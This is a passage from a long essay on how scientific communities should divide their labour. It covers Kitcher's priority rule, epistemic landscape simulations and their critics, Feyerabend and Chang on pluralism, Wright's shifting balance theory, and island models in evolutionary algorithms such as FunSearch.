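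Suppose that a second discovery of the same thing is worth nothing. Programme A has a 0.6 chance of success, which another researcher would raise by 0.05, and programme B has a 0.2 chance, which she would raise by 0.06. The chances are independent. Her contribution to A matters to society only if B fails, so it is worth 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Her contribution to B matters only if A fails, so it is worth 0.06 × 0.4 = 0.024. She would therefore do more good at A. If every success earns credit, however, and her share depends on what she adds, she will prefer B, because 0.06 is more than 0.05. Now suppose that only the first success earns credit, and that each programme is equally likely to be first when both succeed. Her expected credit is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 at A and 0.06 × 0.7 = 0.042 at B, so she joins A. This priority rule sends more people to the more promising programme than a rule that rewards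 every success, which is better for society when it needs the discovery only once.

Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that Kitcher and Strevens take the reliability of findings for granted. In Kitcher's model, anyone can see at once whether an answer is correct. In real research, someone has to repeat the work to find out whether a finding is wrong, but the priority rule gives them little or no credit for doing so. A community might therefore divide its researchers well among rival programmes and still fail to check their findings.

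Another objection is that the priority rule can put some researchers at a disadvantage. Rubin and Schneider (2020) argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that this can happen because news of a discovery has to spread through the community. If news from a famous laboratory travels faster, that laboratory may get the credit for something a less prominent one found at the same time. Researchers whose work travels slowly would then have less to gain from taking up a neglected programme, so the incentive that Kitcher and Strevens rely on would be weaker for them.

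Both models also require researchers to know a great deal, since they must have some idea of how likely each method is to work and how much another person would add. Kitcher replies that philosophers idealise in the same way when they give theories exact degrees of support, and that scientists do have an everyday sense that too many people are working on something. His reply seems fair for a race between two known methods, but it is less convincing when nobody has yet found the good approaches.

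### Searching without knowing the odds

Weisberg and Muldoon built their epistemic landscape for this second kind of problem, in which researchers cannot compare prospects in advance. In their simulations, the landscape is a 101 by 101 grid of approaches whose edges wrap around. Most of the approaches are worthless, but there are two hills of valuable ones.

They compared three kinds of researcher. A "control" climbs hills and ignores everyone else. A "follower" looks at the eight neighbouring approaches, moves to one that others have already tried if it is better than her own, and tries something new only when no such approach is available. A "maverick" prefers neighbouring approaches that nobody has tried, as long as her last step did not take her downhill. Researchers leave a mark on each approach they try, which loosely represents a publication.

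Ten controls found both peaks in 95 runs out of 100, but took 6,075 cycles on average. Ten followers never found both, and even two hundred did so only 12 per cent of the time, because most of them kept retracing their own and each other's paths through areas of no value. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 per cent of runs and took 80 cycles on average. Weisberg and Muldoon also measured epistemic progress, the share of valuable approaches that somebody has visited. Four hundred followers reached 0.17, and four hundred mavericks reached 0.90 within 200 cycles.

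The most interesting result for the division of labour came from mixed groups. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to four hundred followers, progress rose from 0.17 to 0.28. Adding ten mavericks to a hundred followers raised it by only 0.08, so they inferred that the mavericks had led followers towards more valuable approaches as well as finding some themselves. But ten mavericks on their own reached about 0.12 in the same time, so the larger mixed group made roughly as much progress as its mavericks and followers did separately, added together, and the smaller one made less. The number of approaches tried, valuable or not, is stronger evidence that mavericks help followers. In a population of four hundred, replacing between 2 and 10 per cent of the followers with mavericks tripled and then quadrupled that number.

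In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, a population made up only of mavericks does better than a mixture of mavericks and followers. They recommend a few mavericks among many followers only because they also assume that being a maverick costs more, since a maverick cannot borrow as many techniques or as much equipment from her neighbours. This assumption is plausible, but the model leaves out costs, so a funder cannot use it to work out how many mavericks to pay for.

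Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found a more serious problem in the original code. Weisberg and Muldoon wrote that controls on flat ground should keep walking and occasionally change direction. In the code, controls stood still 98 per cent of the time and otherwise took a step in a random direction, which was the main reason they were slow. The code for one of the other two rules also contained errors, and Alexander and colleagues attribute most of the apparent benefit of diversity to these mistakes.

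Alexander and colleagues tried two simple rules to see how well a sensible researcher could do alone. Under the first, ten researchers walked at random on flat ground and went straight uphill once they reached a slope. They found both peaks in about 99 per cent of runs, taking 249 steps on average. Under the second, ten researchers walked in straight lines and ignored the hills. They found both peaks in more than 99 per cent of runs, taking 1,855 steps on average. Mavericks are still quicker, at 80 cycles, but much of the gap between researchers who use information about others and those who do not was an artefact of the code.

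Alexander and colleagues also studied more rugged landscapes, using a framework from theoretical biology in which the value of one component of an approach depends on the others. A new instrument might help with one statistical method and hurt with another, so there can be many separate peaks. On such landscapes, learning from others helps only in particular circumstances, and a uniform population can sometimes do better than a mixed one. Whether a field should divide its labour in this way depends on the shape of its landscape, which its members may have no way of knowing.

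Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, defends a version of the original idea. She agrees that Weisberg and Muldoon's model does not support a mixture, but blames implausible choices in how they set it up. In her own model, explorers look for approaches unlike anyone else's, and extractors work close to what others have done. Mixed groups do better, provided researchers are not too rigid in choosing their next project or too ignorant of their colleagues' work. If a researcher can move only one step at a time and sees only her immediate neighbours, an explorer has little chance of finding distant approaches, and an extractor may never hear that anyone has found them.

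So the simulations support a narrower claim than Weisberg and Muldoon's. A researcher who knows what others have tried can avoid repeating it, which speeds up the search on a simple landscape. A mixture of explorers and extractors can also do better than either kind alone when researchers are mobile and well informed. Neither result establishes a proportion of explorers that would suit every field.

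### What researchers need to know about each other

None of these arguments requires researchers to communicate less, and some fail if they do. Kitcher's prize-seekers leave the crowded method because they can see that it is crowded. If they did not know what others were doing, and compared only what each could achieve alone, they would all choose the method more likely to succeed. Mavericks need to know which approaches earlier researchers have tried, or they cannot tell which are new. Kuhn's chemists disagreed about phlogiston although both sides accepted the measurements of weight. Similarly, the olive laboratories could share one database and still have some people working on the spray and others on the fertiliser.

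Kitcher's model, however, keeps the probabilities fixed while people work, so it leaves out something that worried Zollman. Suppose the ten researchers share their results, and two early ones are each twice as likely if the first method is right as if the second is. The odds on the first method rise from 1.5 to 6, a probability of 0.86. If the second method is right, these results are misleading, but nobody can know that yet. The prize-seekers all move to the first method, because even a researcher alone on the second would have less chance of the prize than one of ten on the first. The community would do best to keep three people on the second method. A funder who has read the same results could pay three people to stay there, without hiding the results from anyone.

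## The case for keeping several systems of thought permanently

Once somebody finds the molecule's structure, Kitcher's community no longer needs the three people on the second method. Pluralists think a field should keep supporting rival systems of thought even after one of them succeeds. A successful theory may have faults that only a rival's supporters would find, and no single system is likely to do everything people want from a science.

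### Feyerabend on facts that only a rival reveals

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who overlapped with Kuhn at Berkeley around 1960, read *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in draft and objected to the idea that a mature science works with one paradigm at a time. Kuhn thought that researchers who push a single paradigm as far as it will go eventually run into results it cannot handle, which leads to a crisis. Feyerabend replied in letters that this is not the only way to reach a crisis, and not obviously the best. *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism* (Chang 2024) discusses these letters.

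In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, Feyerabend (1962) argues against the rule, accepted by many scientists and philosophers, that a new theory must agree with the established one wherever the established one has succeeded. Observations test only part of a theory, and only to limited precision, so a new theory can agree with every result so far and still contradict the old one where nobody has checked. Scientists who reject it for that contradiction prefer the old theory only because it came first.

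The rule also prevents some tests. Feyerabend's example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. The nineteenth-century form of the second law of thermodynamics rules out any machine that does work just by drawing heat from surroundings at one temperature, such as a ship that runs on the warmth of the sea. Feyerabend thinks a Brownian particle is such a machine, since the liquid's heat keeps it moving against the liquid's resistance.

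To show this directly, someone would have to follow the particle's exact motion, calculate the energy it gains and the work it does against the liquid, and check that the liquid loses the same amount of heat. Feyerabend says such measurements are experimentally impossible. In water, the direction of a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across becomes random again within about a tenth of a microsecond.

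The refutation came instead through a rival, the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules. Einstein used it to predict the statistics of a particle's movement, and the physicist Jean Perrin tested the predictions. For the same particle at room temperature, the theory predicts that it will typically drift about 7 thousandths of a millimetre along any one direction in a minute, a distance measurable with a microscope. The rival theory gave experimenters a quantity to measure and a reason to think the result counted against the second law.

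Feyerabend concludes that the right unit for testing is "a whole set of partly overlapping, factually adequate, but mutually inconsistent theories". The rivals have to fit the known facts and, to be useful, disagree about something nobody has yet tested. Feyerabend also thinks they protect a field from dogmatism, because if a single theory lasts long enough, people design their instruments and define their terms to suit it, and put aside results that don't fit.

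Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, disputes the example. He agrees that nobody could read a correct description of Brownian motion straight off the data. But he argues that scientists did not need an alternative theory to justify a description that directly refutes thermodynamics, and did not think at the time that they needed one. He accepts that a successful rival theory can give such a description inductive support. *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988) replies that the second law was not refuted before experiments confirmed the kinetic theory's predictions, and could not have been refuted until some rival theory's predictions had succeeded.

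This dispute is about whether a rival was necessary. Rivals can be worth keeping even if they aren't necessary, because they can make a refutation easier to find or believe, and Laymon concedes part of this. But if Laymon is right, Feyerabend can no longer claim that anyone who cares about evidence *must* maintain rivals, and would have to show that the benefits of keeping them outweigh the drawbacks.

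### Chang's two kinds of benefit

Chang defends a broader pluralism in his book *Is Water H₂O?* (2012). Chang (2016), a lecture about the book in *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism*, defines pluralism as a commitment to maintain multiple "systems of practice" in each field. A system of practice is a coherent set of activities that people carry out with certain aims. Two systems can therefore have different aims as well as different claims about the world.

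Some of the benefits come simply from tolerating several systems. Scientists cannot predict which line of work will succeed, so they should pursue several, which is much like Kuhn's argument about spreading risk. Chang also thinks that different systems are good at different things, and he illustrates this with the chemistry of water. Early nineteenth-century chemists knew that hydrogen and oxygen combine in a ratio of about 1 to 8 by weight. An oxygen atom therefore weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if water is HO, and 16 times as much if water is H₂O. Chemists needed the formula to find the atomic weights, and vice versa.

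Nineteenth-century chemists studied the makeup of substances in at least five ways. Some only measured the weights in which substances combine, which suited chemical analysis. Others used electrolysis, which splits substances with an electric current, and explained reactions by electrical attraction between atoms. A third group, following Amedeo Avogadro, assumed that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, which gave water the formula H₂O. Organic chemists classified compounds by which parts could replace one another, and a fifth group tried to find the shapes of molecules. Each group produced results that the others had little interest in or could not easily get.

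Having several systems also brings benefits when they interact. People can combine them, as satellite navigation does with Newtonian orbits, quantum-mechanical clocks and corrections from relativity. They can borrow from a rival system, as Lavoisier did when he built his new chemistry on results from phlogiston theorists, including Joseph Priestley's production of oxygen and Henry Cavendish's work on water. Competition also makes it harder for a group to leave its weak arguments unexamined or to ignore an aim that a rival is meeting.

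### Electrolysis from 1800 to Arrhenius

In 1800, shortly after Alessandro Volta announced the battery, William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle passed a current through water and got hydrogen and oxygen. This looked like good evidence for Lavoisier's view that water is a compound of the two. But if the current breaks up a particle of water, both gases should come out in the same place, and the hydrogen appeared at one wire and the oxygen at the other, almost two inches away. Later experimenters got the gases to appear as much as three feet apart. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Is Water H₂O? (2)*, they still came out at separate places when Humphry Davy held the water in separate gold cups joined only by a damp strand of asbestos.

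Johann Wilhelm Ritter concluded that water was an element and that the current did not split it. He thought that water combined with positive electricity at one wire to make oxygen, and with negative electricity at the other to make hydrogen. This easily explained why the gases appeared at separate wires, but it contradicted Lavoisier. By then most chemists sided with Lavoisier, and Chang (2012), in *Water*, says that they excluded Ritter's theory rather than refuting it.

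Those who thought water was a compound had to find another explanation. Some supposed that one of the two parts travelled invisibly through the water to the other wire. Theodor Grotthuss proposed in 1806 that the molecules form a chain between the wires, each with a positive hydrogen end and a negative oxygen end. The negative wire pulls the hydrogen off the nearest molecule, the oxygen left behind takes the hydrogen from the next molecule, and so on down the chain, leaving a spare oxygen at the far end. Michael Faraday criticised all the earlier theories in the 1830s and put forward his own, based on an unusual idea of force. Rudolf Clausius thought that random motion must produce every possible combination of the atoms, so water always contains some loose hydrogen and oxygen.

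Svante Arrhenius proposed the modern answer late in the century. Water contains charged particles, called ions, before the current starts. The negative wire picks up positive hydrogen ions from the water around it, and the positive wire picks up negative ions made of oxygen and hydrogen. A single molecule therefore doesn't have to give up its two parts at opposite ends of the vessel.

Chang traces Arrhenius's breakthrough to three of the earlier systems. Jöns Jacob Berzelius, who explained chemical combination by electrical attraction, contributed the idea of charged parts. Faraday weakened the assumption that electrical attraction and repulsion explain everything, and Clausius supplied the idea that molecules come apart on their own because of their motion. Chang argues that if any one of these systems had held a monopoly, Arrhenius could not have made his breakthrough, at least in the form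 it took.

### Would a unified field have got there sooner?

We can't know how research on electrolysis would have gone if nineteenth-century chemists had agreed on a single theory, and Chang's claim doesn't rule out a quicker route. Still, there is reason to think that early agreement would have done harm. The obvious candidate for a consensus was Grotthuss's chain theory, in which molecules stay whole until the current pulls them apart. Arrhenius needed the opposite assumption, that molecules split before any current is applied, and chemists who had settled on Grotthuss's theory would have had little reason to look for it.

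Having so many theories also slowed progress at the end. When Arrhenius told his professor, Per Cleve, about his new theory, Cleve said it was very interesting and then said goodbye. He later explained that so many theories had come and gone that he expected this one to disappear too. His expectation was reasonable in a field full of short-lived theories, but it shows how a good theory can be overlooked among many bad ones.

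Chang argues more boldly that unity did hold back chemistry when chemists dropped phlogiston in the late eighteenth century, and that they should have kept it. At least 23 writers of the time connected phlogiston with electricity, and in 1926 the chemist G. N. Lewis compared it to the electron. Chang suggests that chemists who believed metals were full of phlogiston might have tried to isolate it, and come across the photoelectric effect or cathode rays much earlier. This is hard to assess. Cathode rays need a better vacuum than early nineteenth-century pumps could produce, and Chang himself says that counterfactual history of science is difficult to write.

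Electrochemists in these communities read and attacked each other's theories, and Chang thinks these arguments made them a community. The main exception was Ritter's view, which most chemists knew about but ignored because they rejected it. Experimental methods meanwhile became fairly standard. So theoretical electrochemistry had many theories, and many links between the people who held them.

Chang distinguishes two kinds of pluralism. Tolerant pluralism requires only that no system suppresses the others. Each group may believe that it alone is right and ignore its rivals, and Chang thinks that Kuhn's normal science could continue inside such a group. Interactive pluralism, which he regards as the higher form, also asks the groups to learn from one another. Isolated groups could achieve only tolerant pluralism, whereas Arrhenius's theory is evidence for the interactive kind.

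### What it costs, and when a system may go

One objection is that a field has too few researchers to keep every system of thought. Kitcher's example of methods that need a critical mass gives a rough illustration. Its hundred researchers could fully staff three systems at thirty people each. If they spread evenly over five, each system would have 74 per cent of its full chance of success, which may still be worthwhile. Over ten, each would have only 26 per cent. If all the systems are equally valuable and their contributions simply add up, ten thinly staffed systems would produce less than three fully staffed ones.

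Chang accepts a limit on the number of systems. He wants "as many of the best systems as we can afford to maintain", and leaves the division of resources to the imperfect methods by which democracies settle competing claims. He also suggests that historians and philosophers can look after some abandoned systems without taking specialists away from their work. He followed instructions from 1806 to grow a branching "tree" of silver from a wire, and says that the result surprises many professional chemists today. Such work takes few resources, but it is very different from the work that led to Arrhenius.

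Chang also denies that pluralism means accepting anything. In his 2012 lecture he contrasts it with relativism, which he thinks gives up on judgement, and says that a field should foster worthwhile systems. He counts a system as worthwhile if it lets people learn something from the world. He would not drop a system just because a rival is more successful, and he would keep even some failing systems as reminders of aims that nobody has met. Feyerabend's 1962 argument is stricter because it excludes theories that contradict the known facts from its set of "factually adequate" rivals.

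Neither gives a rule for deciding which systems are best, and this matters most when money is short. Chang says that a field should at least watch every theory with a non-negligible chance of being right, in case new evidence favours it. Watching takes few resources when other people's experiments happen to bear on the theory. But in Zollman's bandit models, people learn about a treatment only if someone uses it, so someone has to keep using it.

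### Where pluralism departs from transient diversity

Much of Chang's case is compatible with transient diversity. By the 1860s the idea of valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, had allowed chemists to combine three of the five systems and agree on H₂O. Chang says that even people who want eventual unity should welcome a period in which several systems develop side by side, and Zollman could give the same advice.

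Zollman and Chang disagree about whether a field should eventually settle on one system. Zollman counted lasting disagreement as a failure, which makes sense in his models, where using the worse option is a waste once people know which is better. Chang denies that a single number can rank systems that serve different aims. Chemistry lost something in the agreement of the 1860s, because the new structural chemistry set aside the question of why atoms bond at all. Other chemists kept working on electrical attraction and the theory of heat, and founded physical chemistry. Chang therefore sees unification as a temporary stage, after which a field divides again.

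A monist, who thinks each field should end with one theory, can answer that this only shows the unified theory was incomplete. Quantum mechanics later explained bonding, and perhaps one theory will eventually serve every aim. Chang thinks this unlikely, and the history of chemistry so far does not settle the question.

Zollman ends a run of his model once every agent is nearly certain that the better treatment is better. This is reasonable in the model, since anyone who uses a treatment is also testing it. Feyerabend, however, thinks that people can use a theory successfully for a long time without meeting the facts that refute it, because they need a rival theory to know where to look. If he is right, near-certainty that a theory is true is a poor reason to stop work on its rivals, since the theory may have passed only the tests its supporters thought of.

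## The case for separate groups that occasionally exchange ideas

Chang wants rival systems to learn from one another, but in Zollman's models too much contact makes everyone agree too soon. A field could avoid this by letting its groups work alone most of the time and exchange ideas now and then. The geneticist Sewall Wright proposed a similar arrangement in 1931 to explain how species adapt.

### Wright's shifting balance

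Wright pictured evolution as movement over an adaptive landscape. Each point on the landscape is a possible mix of gene variants in a population, and the point's height is the population's average fitness, roughly how many offspring its members leave. Natural selection pushes a population uphill until it reaches a peak. The population can get stuck on a low peak, like the hill-climbing researchers in Weisberg and Muldoon's model.

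*A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* (Coyne, Barton and Turelli, 1997) illustrates this with two genes that might affect an animal's coat, each with a dominant and a recessive form. Animals that show both dominant forms are camouflaged and have a fitness of 1. Animals that show both recessive forms are also camouflaged but have a fitness of 0.8, perhaps because they are less fertile. Animals that show one dominant and one recessive form are easy for predators to see, and have a fitness of 0.4 or 0.2. If the whole population is recessive for both genes, an animal that acquires a dominant variant of one of them does much worse than its neighbours. Selection removes the variant, and the population never reaches the better combination.

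Wright thought that a species therefore needs a "trial and error mechanism on a grand scale", and that it has one if it is divided into many small, partly isolated groups. The process has three phases:

1. In a small group, a harmful variant can become common by luck, as ten coin tosses give at least seven heads about one time in six, while a thousand tosses practically never give seven hundred. Biologists call this genetic drift. It can carry a group down from its peak and across the valley.
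2. Selection then takes the group up the new, higher peak.
3. Because its members now do better, the group sends out more migrants than others do, and these pull the neighbouring groups towards the same peak.

The groups have to be small because drift weakens quickly as they grow. In the simplest case, a new variant lowers fitness by s in animals with one copy and does no harm in animals with two. The population's average fitness is lowest when half of all copies of the gene are the new variant, so the variant can only get past that point by luck. Wright showed that in a group of N animals the chance of this is proportional to about e^(−Ns). If s is 0.1, this factor is 0.14 for a group of 20 animals and about two billionths for a group of 200.

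### The critics and the defenders

Coyne and colleagues accept that drift can sometimes carry a small group to a new peak, but think it is often unnecessary. The environment may change so that the valley disappears for a while, or a ridge may connect the peaks. For example, a burnet moth mimics one poisonous species in central Europe and another in Italy. Two genes control the difference, and one of the two intermediate forms looks fairly similar to the Italian model. Where that model is common, the intermediate form may do well enough for selection alone to take the moths from one pattern to the other.

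Their more serious objection is about how the gain spreads. Spreading requires migrants, but migrants also undo drift by bringing the old genes back. A group that has found a better peak is at first surrounded by groups that have not. If too many animals arrive from them, the new combination disappears, and if too few animals move between groups, it doesn't spread. For selection alone to carry the new peak into a neighbouring group, the share of migrants per generation has to be larger than s. With s at 0.1 and groups of 20, that means more than two migrants per generation, while the usual rule of thumb is that groups drift apart only with about one or fewer. Below the required level, a neighbouring group can still change, but it needs some luck of its own, which makes the process slow. An ordinary beneficial gene spreads much more easily because it is useful from the first copy.

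In the critics' own mathematical model, intermediate rates of migration can give the highest average fitness, as Wright suspected, but only for a limited range of group sizes and strengths of selection. The critics add that two groups may evolve different beneficial combinations of genes, and that when their members interbreed, the offspring inherit parts of each combination and may have neither in full.

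Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight defended Wright in 1998. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (2000) replied in *Is Wright's Shifting Balance Process Important in Evolution?*, which lists nine arguments from that defence, including that most species are subdivided, that genes often interact, and that selection between groups works in the laboratory. One laboratory example was an experiment that kept hens in cages of nine sisters and bred from the cages that laid most. At first the caged hens injured one another and laid far fewer eggs than unselected hens, but after six generations of selection they laid nearly as many. Wade and Goodnight concluded that selecting groups had worked where selecting individuals had failed. The critics answered that the unselected hens lived alone, where they could not fight, and that nobody in the experiment had selected individual hens. They also thought that evidence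 for each part of Wright's process was weak evidence for the whole, because the process needs selection, drift and migration to be "finely balanced".

Goodnight and Wade (2000), in *The Ongoing Synthesis*, replied in turn. O'Fallon and Adler (2006) still described the theory as debated and noted that different models had led to different conclusions about its plausibility. In *Teaching Evolution*, Coyne admits that he is biased but thinks the critique reduced enthusiasm for the theory. He reports that Wright's colleague James Crow stopped accepting the theory because of the paper. The critics seem to have the better argument about whether most adaptations arose this way, since no one has produced a clear case in which all three phases occurred.

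For research communities it matters more whether a divided population can search well under the right conditions, and Coyne and colleagues agree that in principle it can. They compare Wright's process to simulated annealing, in which a computer sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a low peak, but less and less often as the search goes on. If the programmer reduces the frequency slowly enough, the method is certain to find the best solution. Coyne and colleagues see no reason to think that natural populations behave like this. But a programmer can choose the size of the groups and the rate of migration, and a funder has some control over both.

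### Islands in a computer

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that solves a problem by keeping a population of candidate solutions, scoring them, and replacing the worse ones with altered copies of the better ones. In an island model the population is divided. Suppose someone wants a good school timetable and has 1,000 candidates:

1. She puts them on ten islands of 100, and each island evolves by itself.
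2. After a fixed number of generations, the migration interval, she copies some candidates from each island. The interval might be 50 generations, and the migrants the two best timetables.
3. She sends the copies along a topology, which fixes the islands that exchange with each other. In a ring, each island sends to the next one.
4. A replacement rule decides which residents make way. Here the newcomers replace the two worst timetables on the island.
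5. The islands then evolve alone again until the next exchange.

These settings determine how long the islands stay different. If the best timetable doubles its number of copies every generation, it takes over a single mixed population of 1,000 in little more than ten generations. In the ring, it has to migrate nine times, 50 generations apart, so it needs at least 400 generations to reach the last island. Islands it hasn't reached yet keep improving their own timetables.

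Programmers have often reported that islands find better solutions than one large population. In the late 1990s, Darrell Whitley, Soraya Rana and Robert Heckendorn pointed out that many of the test problems were separable, meaning the score is a sum of parts that can be solved independently. Islands may be particularly suited to these problems. If one island has the best arrangement for the mornings and another the best for the afternoons, a single migrant can bring the two together, and crossover, which joins pieces of two candidates, can combine them. This works less well when a change to the mornings makes the afternoons worse.

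Jörg Lässig and Dirk Sudholt proved that the advantage can be very large. According to the summary in *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011), they constructed a problem on which islands with migration find the best solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size. On the same problem, a single mixed population almost certainly needs exponential time, and so do islands that never exchange anything.

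A simpler, invented puzzle shows how this can happen. A solver has to make 20 choices in a row, each between two directions that look equally good at first. One direction in each pair leads to a dead end that small changes cannot escape. In a mixed population, everybody copies whoever is slightly ahead before the dead end shows, so they all go the same way and get only one try at each choice. Ten isolated groups get ten tries at the whole sequence, which is hardly better. If the groups make each choice separately and then all copy the group that has got furthest, only one of them has to choose correctly each time.

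| Arrangement | Chance of making all 20 choices correctly |
|---|---|
| One mixed population | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ten groups that never exchange | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Ten groups that exchange after every five choices | 0.5 per cent |
| Ten groups that exchange after every two choices | 56 per cent |
| Ten groups that exchange after every choice, once the dead end has shown | 98 per cent |

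If the groups exchange ideas before the dead end shows, they do no better than the mixed population, because they all copy a group that may have chosen wrongly. If they wait for five choices, each group has only a 1 in 32 chance of still being on the right path, and there is a good chance that none is. So the best time to exchange ideas is soon after the results of a choice become visible.

Lässig and Sudholt chose their problem because it needs alternating periods of isolation and contact, so their proof shows that such problems exist but not how common they are. At least one other kind exists, since *General Upper Bounds on the Running Time of Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (2012) mentions a similar result by Neumann, Oliveto, Rudolph and Sudholt for islands that use crossover.

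Letting each island hear from only one neighbour, in a ring, also slows the search less than one might expect. *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* reports that if each island passes its best solution to the next in every generation, the waiting time for an improvement shrinks to about its square root. Suppose one island would need 10,000 generations on average to find the next improvement. On the ring, one island works from the best solution in the first generation, two in the second, and so on, so after 141 generations they have made about 10,000 attempts between them. If all 141 islands had received the solution immediately, they would have needed about 71 generations, so the ring takes only about twice as long.

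### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Some recent systems use islands to search for new mathematics and algorithms. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses a language model to write short programs, then runs and scores them. It found larger cap sets in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known. (A cap set is a collection of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line.) The system keeps its programs on ten islands. To get a new program, it picks an island, prompts the model to improve on two programs from it, and adds the result to the same island.

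Instead of regular migration, FunSearch deletes all the programs on the five of its ten islands whose best programs score lowest, every four hours. It restarts each of these islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This reduces variety quickly, because after one reset all ten islands descend from at most five of the original islands, and later resets can only lower that number. But the copies soon differ again because the model keeps altering them separately.

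AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor from 2025, works on longer programs and combines islands with MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates by their features and keeps the best one of each kind. A program that is mediocre overall can then survive because it is, for example, the best of the very short ones. The AlphaEvolve white paper reports worse results when the system runs without certain parts, such as the whole evolutionary loop or the stronger language model, but none of these tests removes only the islands. AlphaEvolve's successes are therefore evidence for evolutionary search with a language model, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from separating the populations.

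### A model of human groups

Unlike programs on an island, people forget things and copy them badly. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, include these losses in a model of technology. They simulated 600 people, either in one group or split equally into 5, 10 or 60 groups. Inventions form a branching tree. Someone starts with A or B, can improve A to AA or AB, and so on, and an invention's complexity is its level on the tree. In each time step, a person has a 0.5 per cent chance of improving on the most complex item she knows. She then copies items from members of her group, with a 20 per cent chance of losing each level of what she copies. Finally, she has a 1 per cent chance of spending the next step with another group, taking everything she knows, before returning to her own.

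The most important setting is r, which determines how much variety an inventor needs. To improve an item of complexity C, she must know at least C^r different items. If r is 1, knowing the earlier steps on one branch is enough. If r is 1.6, improving an item of complexity 5 requires knowing 13 items, so she needs to know several branches.

A single group did best when r was 1, five groups did best when it was 1.3, and ten did best when it was 1.6. The single group converged on a few branches and ran out of new combinations. Sixty groups of ten people could invent complex items but could not keep them. A person copies an item of complexity 10 perfectly with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. If ten people try, there is about a one-in-three chance that they all fail, while with 120 people the chance is about one in a million.

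As the chance of visiting another group rose from 1 to 2, 4 and then 10 per cent, the ten groups' repertoires became more alike. Lower rates always led to greater final complexity, although the groups took longer to reach it. Derex and colleagues warn that this result depends on visitors always going home, so that contact never changes the size of a group. Intermediate rates are best in another model they cite, in which culture and population size affect each other.

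The advantage of division therefore depends on the assumption that new ideas come from combining old ones from different lines of work. Derex and colleagues support this with an analysis of 17.9 million academic papers, in which papers that drew on unusual combinations of earlier work were more likely to have a high impact. Partly connected groups had also done better in a laboratory experiment by Derex and Boyd. But the model assumes that variety is needed, and in models without this assumption, larger populations do better. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, the number of tools that a population can sustain grows with the square of its size for some kinds of invention and with the fourth power for inventions that combine existing tools. Merging two separate populations gives them twice their previous total of the first kind and eight times their previous total of the second, so in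 that model combination is a reason to bring people together.

The board game Go provides some historical evidence. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds that, after the Second World War, players used the widest variety of openings when they belonged to many small communities, and that variety declined as they gathered in fewer, larger ones. The paper presents this as support for partial fragmentation. However, variety may also have declined because better communication, and later strong computer programs, taught players that some openings were bad.

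### From islands to research groups

Wright needed small groups because only chance can move a population to lower fitness. A laboratory, however, may deliberately spend three years on a method that works worse than the standard one because its members expect it to improve, and it can do so with fifty people as well as with five. This removes the tightest constraint in Wright's theory, since the groups don't have to be tiny and the rate of exchange doesn't have to be balanced against drift. Isolation is also less necessary, since researchers can read everyone else's results and still choose to keep working on something unpromising.

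Ideas also travel differently from genes. A migrant gene has its effect whether or not anyone understands it, and too many migrants can wipe out a local adaptation. A migrant program likewise runs on any island. But researchers who receive a paper from a distant group can ignore it, misunderstand it or adopt the whole method, so outside ideas are less likely to swamp a group's own work, and the group is more likely to miss something useful. Derex and colleagues' model is closer to how researchers exchange ideas, because a person in it can learn a complex item only if she already knows enough others. People in that model also move between groups, bringing everything they know and working with their hosts for a while, which is more like spending a year as a visiting researcher than subscribing to the other group's journal.

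The analogy is weakest on selection. FunSearch scores every program the same way within minutes, which shows which islands are behind. Research groups grow when they get grants, students and credit, which depend only partly on how good their ideas are. If the Spanish-speaking olive laboratories have a richer ministry, the spray may spread because of the ministry's money. Coyne and colleagues objected to Wright on similar grounds, arguing that a population is more likely to expand because of the climate or an empty habitat than because it has reached a slightly higher peak. And if groups disagree about what counts as success, they have no single score for choosing which ideas should spread.

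Funders also rarely close the weaker half of a field and restart it with students of the stronger half. Doing this in a computer loses little, because the deleted programs can be stored. When a research group closes, skills that nobody has written down are lost, and Chang would add that a system which looks weak by one measure may be the only one that serves some other aim. But the lack of reseeding may matter less than it seems, since Derex and colleagues' model never removes a group and its moderately divided populations still do well. Those populations need visitors whose hosts add the new idea to what they already have.

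If a field's advances mostly come from combining distant lines of work, a small number of separate groups does best in these models, provided each is big enough to preserve its own skills. The best arrangements in Derex and colleagues' simulations had 60 to 120 people in a group, and groups of ten were too small. Those numbers depend on the error rate they chose, but small groups can lose skills in any field whose methods are hard to learn. Dividing a field of fifty people into ten groups would probably lose more than it gained. If each advance builds only on the one before, a single group does best in the model.

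How often the groups should exchange ideas depends on how long it takes to discover an approach's faults. If it takes three years to find out whether treated olive trees survive, laboratories that compare leaf growth every week may all choose the same treatment before anyone knows whether it works. Laboratories that meet every fifteen years may each spend a decade on something that another has already found useless. Meeting every three or four years, with a few longer visits in between, would be closer to what works best in the models. A field with little time should exchange ideas more often, because infrequent contact produces better results only after a longer time. Lazer and Friedman's network model has much the same trade-off.

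## The case that fragmentation mainly slows research

Zollman's sparse networks and Derex and colleagues' divided populations both take longer than a single well-connected group, but are defended on the grounds that they eventually reach better results. When they don't, dividing a field only slows it down. Sceptics think this happens more often than Zollman's results suggest, and some have built models in which division does lasting damage.

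### Where the advantage of fewer links disappears

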